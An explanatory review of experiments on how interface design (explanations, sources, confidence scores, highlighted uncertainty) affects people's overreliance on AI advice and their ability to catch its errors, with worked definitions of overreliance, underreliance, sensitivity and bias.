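# How interface design affects people's ability to catch AI errors: the experimental evidence

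## What overreliance on AI is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A dermatologist who accepts a program's mistaken reading of a skin lesion overrelies on it, as does a programmer who approves a faulty change that an AI wrote. Rejecting correct output is underreliance. Both matter because organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually have a person make the final decision and count on that person to catch the AI's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses, but EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

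Whether people catch an AI's errors depends partly on what the interface shows beside the AI's output, when it appears, and what people have to do before they can move on. A designer can add the AI's reasons, a confidence score, a delay, or a step at which the person must approve something. Researchers have tested many such changes in controlled experiments, at first with AI systems that give one recommendation at a time and more recently with agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

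Concern about overreliance on automation predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and flight decks where engineers automated the work because they thought the human operator was unreliable, then left the same operator to monitor the automation. Researchers studying vigilance had already found that even a highly motivated person can keep watch for only about half an hour when little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who no longer ran the process by hand also lost the skill they needed to judge it. In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpits used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. They divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the person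 follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Most experiments with single recommendations can only produce errors of commission, because the AI offers an answer every time.

### The typical experiment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a fairly standard experiment. They recruited 400 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Each answered two hard multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test and counted by eye the chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of a jar. Participants first answered alone. Then they saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right.

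The researchers prepared the advice beforehand and drew it at random so that half of the advice on the law questions was wrong, regardless of how accurate GPT-4o would have been. Experimenters normally do this because an AI's real answers might contain too few mistakes in a ten-minute session to measure how people respond to them. The drawback is that the error rate is artificial, and people reject advice less readily when errors are rare.

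The groups differed in the interface they saw. The first group saw plain advice with a short explanation. The second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, the third saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and the fourth saw an argument or a calculation without the final answer. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, a reliable difference in behaviour between the groups is evidence about the interface.

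Studies differ in whether participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the task and advice together, because many real jobs include no independent first judgement and people may cling to their first answer. Bo and colleagues had participants answer first, because they wanted them to engage with the problem and worried that showing the advice immediately would artificially increase overreliance. They also conceded that answering first may itself make people think harder. The choice of procedure therefore probably affects the results, separately from any effect of the interface design.

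### Definitions and a worked example

Three rates describe what people do with the AI's outputs:

- Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs
- Error detection rate = wrong outputs noticed ÷ all wrong outputs

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so a person who does this perfectly has zero overreliance and zero underreliance. When the only choice is to accept or reject, the error detection rate is 100% minus the overreliance rate. In longer tasks, the two rates may not add up to 100%, because a person can notice an error and still let it through.

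Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. With interface A, a person accepts all 80 right ones and corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones. With interface B, the same person accepts 70 of the right ones, wrongly changes the other 10, and corrects 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 75% |
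| Overreliance | 75% | 25% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 12.5% |
| Error detection rate | 25% | 75% |

Anyone who looked only at the number of correct answers would call the interfaces equal. Yet with A three quarters of the AI's errors get through, and with B one quarter. The arithmetic behind the tie is short. If the person fixes every error they catch and spoils every right answer they reject, then

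accuracy = a × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − overreliance)

where a is the share of the AI's outputs that are right. With a at 80%, a point of underreliance costs four times as much accuracy as a point of overreliance, simply because there are four times as many right outputs to spoil. So B's gain of 50 points on the wrong outputs pays for a loss of only 12.5 points on the right ones.

The more accurate the AI is, the more an accuracy score rewards people for accepting its outputs unchecked. If 99% of outputs are right, someone who accepts everything without reading scores 99%, while a reviewer who catches every error but makes 2% of the right outputs wrong scores about 98%.

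People using interface A miss 15 errors but spoil no good answers, while people using interface B miss 5 errors but spoil 10 good answers. B is therefore better if a missed error does more harm than a spoiled answer, and A is better if it does less.

### Why accuracy, agreement and trust mislead

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the point about accuracy with a hypothetical in which the AI is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. One kind cuts the share of recommendations that people accept from 50% to 30%, and people then reject every wrong recommendation. The other kind raises that share from 50% to 90%, and the only recommendations people still reject are right ones.

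Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and detecting faked videos. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-breaking procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the procedure's gains on those cases outweighed its losses on the rest. It therefore suits someone who wants the most correct answers, but is worse than ordinary advice for someone whose job is to stop the AI's errors.

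Agreement rates are flawed in a different way, because people can agree with an AI without relying on it. A doctor who would have given the same diagnosis anyway counts towards agreement just as much as one who changed their diagnosis to match the AI's. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians, who agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases. The AI's influence on the quality of their decisions varied a good deal between kinds of examination. Agreement rates also don't distinguish between accepting correct recommendations and accepting wrong ones. A person who accepted 75 of the 100 recommendations at random would match interface B's agreement rate and get 65 answers right on average.

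Researchers also often use questionnaires to ask participants how far they trust the system, which is easy. But *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that more self-reported trust does not necessarily go with better reliance. People's confidence in their own answers is also a poor guide. On the law questions, Bo and colleagues found that confidence rose more when participants had followed bad advice or ignored good advice than when they had made the right choice.

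### Sensitivity and threshold

Measuring overreliance and underreliance together is much better than using any of these measures, but overreliance can still fall for two different reasons. To separate them, researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

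Suppose every AI output raises some doubt in the person's mind. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than right ones, though with plenty of overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which reflects how well the person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The threshold is the amount of doubt at which the person rejects an output. Someone who becomes more suspicious lowers their threshold, so they reject more wrong outputs but also more right ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

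The standard formulas need only the two rates from above:

sensitivity = z(1 − underreliance) − z(overreliance)

bias = −½ × [z(1 − underreliance) + z(overreliance)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person is guessing. Someone with a sensitivity of 2 and no bias would judge about 84% of outputs correctly. The bias is a measure of where the person's threshold is, and it is negative if they lean towards accepting outputs and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

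For the 100 recommendations, sensitivity is about 1.9 with interface A and 1.8 with interface B, while the bias moves from about −1.6 to −0.2. (A's underreliance of exactly zero has no finite z, so these figures use a common correction that adds half an item to each count and one to each total. The estimate for A is therefore rough.) Interface B cut overreliance from 75% to 25%, apparently by making the person more willing to reject recommendations rather than better at spotting errors. That can be useful where missed errors have serious consequences, but a bold warning might achieve it just as well as an elaborate display.

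The jar-guessing task provides an example of this. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, participants who saw plain advice relied on it 85% of the time when it would not help them, and failed to rely on it 9% of the time when it would have. For participants who had to finish the calculation themselves, the figures were 57% and 33%. The formula gives a sensitivity of roughly 0.3 for both groups. The extra step made people use both good and bad advice less.

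*Beyond Recommender* (2024) similarly found that having the AI play devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

On the law questions, the plain reminder to verify was associated with both lower overreliance (44%, against 56% with no reminder) and lower underreliance (29% against 34%), which is consistent with a gain in sensitivity. This evidence is tentative because the combined measure only just reached statistical significance, the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the same reminder did not significantly improve that measure on the jars.

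People's thresholds can also sit too far towards rejection. When participants in the datasets of Berger and colleagues disagreed with the AI, they took its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI recommended, so the 80% rate is weak evidence that they could spot errors. Together, the two rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.4. An interface that made these participants more suspicious would have moved their threshold further in the wrong direction.

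In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make much the same division using a different method. They compare participants with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and split the difference in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell one case from another.

### One word, several measures

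Studies don't all measure the same thing, which makes their findings harder to apply. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues wrote that the field had no common definition of appropriate reliance, and proposed looking only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. This approach avoids counting people as overreliant when they had independently made the same mistake as the AI.

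Three years later, researchers still disagreed about how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Ten compared people's final decisions with the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had been beneficial or harmful. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so in several of them readers cannot tell whether people became better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or just more suspicious of all advice.

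The word "overreliance" does not always refer to the same fraction. The review's text describes it as agreeing with incorrect advice. The formula in its appendix, however, counts cases where a person changed a correct first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and divides them by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right.

The choice of definition makes a substantial difference to the measured rate. Suppose the person using interface A had first answered every question alone. On the 20 items the AI got wrong, they had made the same mistake on 8 and been right on 12, but then switched to the AI's answer on 7 of those 12. On the 80 items the AI got right, they had been wrong on 20 and switched to the AI's answer on all 20. Overreliance as a share of all wrong outputs is 15 out of 20, or 75%. As a share of the wrong outputs the person initially disagreed with, it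 is 7 out of 12, or 58%. By the formula in the review's appendix, it is 7 out of 32, or 22%. Schoeffer and colleagues instead define overreliance as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. By that standard, interface B produces underreliance, because the person accepts 75% of recommendations from an AI that is right 80% of the time, even though they still accept a quarter of its errors.

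An overreliance percentage means little without knowing its denominator, and comparing two studies that use different denominators cannot show which interface works better. Comparisons between groups within one experiment are more reliable because every group is measured the same way. However, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and seven of them simulated the AI.

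## Explanations shown beside an AI recommendation

Many designers expected that people would catch more of an AI's mistakes if they could see its reasons. For example, if a program labels a hostile product review as positive and highlights the word "great", a reader who notices that the full phrase was "great, another broken one" can overrule the label. In these experiments, an explanation is any reason the system gives for its output, such as highlighted words, a rule or a paragraph of text, whether or not it accurately describes how the system arrived at that output.

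Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, because people who saw them made more correct decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in each of the earlier studies they tabulated, the AI alone did better than people did with its help. In one, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When an AI is that much better than its users, even a worthless explanation can raise their accuracy by making them follow the AI's advice more often.

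### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI and people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered questions from the law school admission test. The AI, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

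Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the interface highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. No program of the time could write a usable explanation for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. About 100 people completed each version of each task. They earned a bonus for right answers and learned after every item whether they were right.

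People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, which was better than both the AI alone and unaided people (82%). With highlights added, accuracy was 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. This would happen if the explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations in general.

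On the book reviews, however, people who saw highlights were about 5 points more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants soon learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy for a human to see.

The experiment also tested a display that highlighted the evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence fell below about 89%. People agreed less often with these uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. This may be because doubting a recommendation does not tell people which answer is right. A badly chosen cut-off is a less likely explanation, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell below it.

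When the researchers asked people how they had used the AI, 17% of those judging reviews mentioned using the explanations to check its reasoning, compared with 2% of those answering law questions. A person has to do much of the logic themselves to find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer to a logic question.

### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that overreliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort. In their theory, people engage with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the AI's answer, when the likely benefit outweighs the effort.

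Vasconcelos and colleagues put the theory in words, but a simple version fits in one line. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong and B the value of getting the answer right. Let D be the effort of doing the task alone and E the effort of checking the AI's answer with the help of its explanation. If a person would find the right answer by either route, engaging is worthwhile when

p × B > the smaller of D and E

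An explanation can make it easier to check an AI's answer only if following the explanation takes less effort than answering the question alone. Otherwise, people have no more reason to check than they had before. When the task is very easy, people catch the errors without help, so an explanation can do little to reduce overreliance. Explanations make the most difference on tasks that are too laborious to do alone but easy to check.

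Explanations can also discourage checking. People have to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong, and a fluent argument may convince them that an error is unlikely. That would explain the higher acceptance that Bansal and colleagues saw. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to exclude the effects of trust from their experiments, for instance by not telling participants how accurate the AI was, so their results are mainly about effort.

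Five studies with 731 people tested the theory using mazes. Each maze had four exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. It was normally right 80% of the time. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could check the answer by following the path instead of solving the maze.

In the first study, 340 people saw the AI's answer with or without the highlighted path, on mazes of different sizes. The researchers then showed another 170 people the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"). A separate group of 114 people solved the largest mazes and earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

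| Change | Maze size | People compared | Fall in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added | 10 × 10 | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path added | 25 × 25 | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path added | 50 × 50 | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
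| Highlighted path added, with bonuses | 50 × 50 | 114 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds, not percentage points. If so, the 1.74 for the largest mazes means the odds of a given person accepting a wrong exit were almost six times as high without the highlighted path. Where the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

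The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. The written directions described the same kind of path, but people who read them did no better than people who saw no explanation. This comparison is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the two explanations contained nearly the same information but differed in how hard they were to use.

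The size of the bonus also mattered. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking earns an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one, but this fiftyfold increase had a smaller estimated effect than the highlighted path did in the same study.

In another study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to find how many credits people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, but people valued explanations more in the conditions where the theory predicts they would.

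In a small exploratory study on the largest mazes, overreliance fell to 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version. A program that can colour the path at the exact point of the error can also already detect the error, and could correct the answer instead. The ordinary highlighted path is a somewhat better model for real systems, but it is still limited because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas an AI's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may contain none.

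Some evidence also counts against the theory, or at least suggests that it applies less widely. Before their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large. They later concluded that five paragraphs had not been much harder than one, since many participants just skimmed for key words. That explanation is plausible, but the direct support for the theory still comes only from maze tasks.

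### The average effect across studies

If few explanations make checking much easier, their average benefit should be small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, measuring accuracy on classification tasks. It gives effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring can be compared.

When people had an AI's recommendation with an explanation, nearly all of the benefit came from the recommendation. They scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants), but only 0.09 higher than people who had the recommendation alone (0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). An advantage of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people who had only the recommendation.

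Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each study for risk of bias (weaknesses that can distort a result, such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment). In the low-risk studies, the effect of adding explanations to the AI's recommendation was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The 0.28 is imprecise because only four studies had high risk, but leaving them out lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The larger benefit over no help at all did not depend on weak studies in this way.

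Haag found no significant difference between showing which features had influenced the AI (0.11), similar examples (0.07), and what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer (−0.02). This fits the maze results. Highlighting is much more useful when it draws a path that people can inspect than when it marks words in a review they could read in 17 seconds anyway.

The meta-analysis pools people's accuracy, not their overreliance, so its small average effect could also hide explanations that help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, as with the beer reviews.

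### Explanations and sources from language models

Haag's comparison of three formats leaves out the one most people now see, a paragraph of reasons that a chatbot writes by default. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied these paragraphs together with links to sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

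Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Each participant saw answers with an explanation, with three clickable sources, with both and with neither. The researchers took the text from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong.

The table gives overreliance and underreliance, with the sensitivity and bias that follow from them.

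| Shown with Theta's answer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 32.8% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without explanations or sources, people's sensitivity (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) was below zero, because the questions were misleading and people found the wrong answers more believable. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer from the AI, Theta. Sources raised sensitivity by about half a point and hardly changed that willingness. When people saw both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither, but they accepted right answers more often.

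Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that few people inspect the evidence in studies of this kind.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% when there were no sources. People chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who does. They spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

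Kim and colleagues found that all of these sources were real and relevant and that most were accurate, even beside wrong answers. The sources were unusually good, since an earlier evaluation they cite found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate ones. Poor sources might do harm, because some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference could partly reflect something else about those three questions.

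Someone who does not know a fact usually needs outside information to check it, however confident the explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise measured how well a language model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that the justifications had to include outside information suited to the subject to improve on that measure. A link to a whole web page still leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, instead links individual claims to their evidence, which should make each claim easier to check.

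Explanations may help more when a problem contains all the information needed to solve it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) again used law school admission questions, this time with explanations from a language model. People who saw these explanations agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers, compared with 63% for people who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 28%. Explanations by human experts helped less (68% and 36%).

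This result is nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found on the same kind of question. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and the researcher had written each one to support its option. A fuller explanation might have helped people work through the question themselves, even when its conclusion was wrong, but comparing the two experiments cannot show whether it did.

### Arguments for one side or both

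In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

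The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Sensitivity | Bias |
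|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning | 54.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People overrelied least on the AI when they saw the two-sided arguments, which did not make them more accepting in general. But people who saw the full reasoning distinguished right answers from wrong ones just as well, accepting more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument came with higher overreliance than the bare answer.

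Part of the confusion comes from the definition of false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer (47%). With a one-sided argument it was 44%, even though people accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce the 7-point gap between the two-sided arguments and the bare answer. The direction is still encouraging. People who saw the two-sided arguments also rejected fewer right answers than those who saw no explanation, whereas the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* came with higher underreliance.

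Across these experiments, people rejected more wrong answers when the interface gave them something to test the answer against. The evidence is strongest for the highlighted path through a wall, followed by links to good sources. It is more tentative for visible contradictions and two-sided arguments. One-sided arguments mostly made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This pattern appears in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in the smaller one by Palod and colleagues. The language model's explanations of the law questions are the main exception.

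Asking users which explanations they find helpful would not identify the good ones. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often (83%) for the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after R1 had answered. This format also had the highest overreliance. They said yes least often (57%) for R1's actual reasoning.

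## Confidence scores and highlighted uncertainty

A confidence display shows the AI's confidence in its output as a number, a phrase or a highlight, without giving reasons for the output. The person then decides which outputs to check. Reading a number takes far less effort than checking an argument, so a display that led people to the errors would save them a lot of work.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the idea with 72 people who judged from a short profile whether someone's income was above a threshold. People who saw the AI's confidence followed its predictions more when the confidence was high and less when it was low, which is what a designer would hope for. Their final answers were no more accurate, however. Unaided people were right about 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the two tended to go wrong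 on the same cases. (A further test of explanations had only nine participants, too few to show much.)

Suppose an AI answers ten yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence in each answer, and gets seven right. A person working alone gets six right. The AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because it is the same for every answer, the person can't use it to tell which three are wrong. How much the person can add depends on how far their own four errors overlap with the AI's three.

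| | The person also gets the AI's three errors wrong | The person's errors all fall on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 1 | 7 |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 0 | 3 |
| Correct answers if the person always accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Most correct answers possible | 7 | 10 |

If the errors overlap completely, the person can do no better than accept every AI answer. If they don't overlap at all, the pair could in principle get all ten right, but only if the person can distinguish the three disagreements where they are right from the four where the AI is right. Someone who always kept their own answer would still get six right.

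Scores that vary from case to case are more useful, since they show where the AI is weak. But overruling the AI on those cases only helps if the person is more accurate on them than the AI is. A yes-or-no answer with 60% confidence is right more often than not, and someone who would be right 55% of the time would make more errors by replacing the AI's answers with their own.

Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with 94 people, again on income prediction. They chose 20 cases on which the AI's confidence was well calibrated. The AI got six of ten cases right where its confidence averaged 60%, and nine of ten where it averaged 90%. People who saw these scores had lower overreliance than people who didn't, but also higher underreliance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The scores apparently made people more cautious without making them much better at telling right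 answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence that people infer from the text

Chatbots don't normally show a confidence score, so people have to guess how confident the system is from how its answer is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. They took the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer, which users never see, and asked people to estimate from its written explanation how likely the answer was to be right.

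They compared people with the model in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. To compute the error, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

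The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This separation is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

Well-calibrated confidence scores do not necessarily discriminate between right and wrong answers. A system that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time has no calibration error, but its scores are useless for finding the mistakes. Conversely, if a system reports 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, its scores are badly inflated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to catch every error.

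In the first experiment, 122 people each rated 40 answers that came with the models' default explanations. The models were GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) and a small version of GPT-4o (2024).

| Model | Questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice, academic subjects | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice, academic subjects | 75% | 60% |
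| GPT-4o mini | Short answers, trivia | 78% | 59% |

If doubt follows bell curves, as in the model of sensitivity and threshold above, these figures correspond to a sensitivity of about 1 for the models' own confidence and about 0.3 for people. The models' confidence partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the text conveyed very little of that information.

People's calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions they mainly overestimated the accuracy of the answers. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to more accurate models might well have guessed too high.

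A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each answer came with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", either alone or followed by a short or long explanation. People's confidence in the answers closely followed this wording. They also thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation was long, although they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the statement alone (57%).

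Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. In these ratings both gaps were narrower for all three models, though people's calibration error generally remained larger than the models'.

Matched wording improved people's estimates but did not change their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where they also chose an answer themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find the right answer among the other three options.

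The exact wording may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Marking words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

A single score or phrase covers the whole answer, but a paragraph from a language model may contain several claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. They recruited Americans without medical jobs, nearly all with at least a bachelor's degree, to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. After exclusions, 192 people remained, 48 in each of four groups.

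Everyone saw the same answers, which GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four were right and four wrong. People could open links in the answer or use a search panel before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

- **Whole answer:** a red bar showing one uncertainty score, which the model had reported for its own answer.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The model had reported these scores too, and the researchers then adjusted them.
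- **Single words:** red shading behind each word, darker where the word was less certain. The uncertainty was 1 minus the probability the model had given to that word. People could raise a threshold to hide the fainter shading.

The table shows overreliance and underreliance, the sensitivity and bias calculated from them, and people's average confidence in their own answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

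| Display | Overreliance | Underreliance | Sensitivity | Bias | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 0.90 | −0.49 | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 0.60 | −0.43 | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 51.9% | 18.0% | 0.87 | −0.48 | 3.96 |
| Single words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 1.02 | −0.69 | 4.16 |

Shading single words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for people who saw no display. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement. No display significantly changed how strongly agreement depended on whether the AI was right, so the differences in sensitivity in the table could easily be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% with the whole-answer score to 65.7% with no display, and those differences were not significant either.

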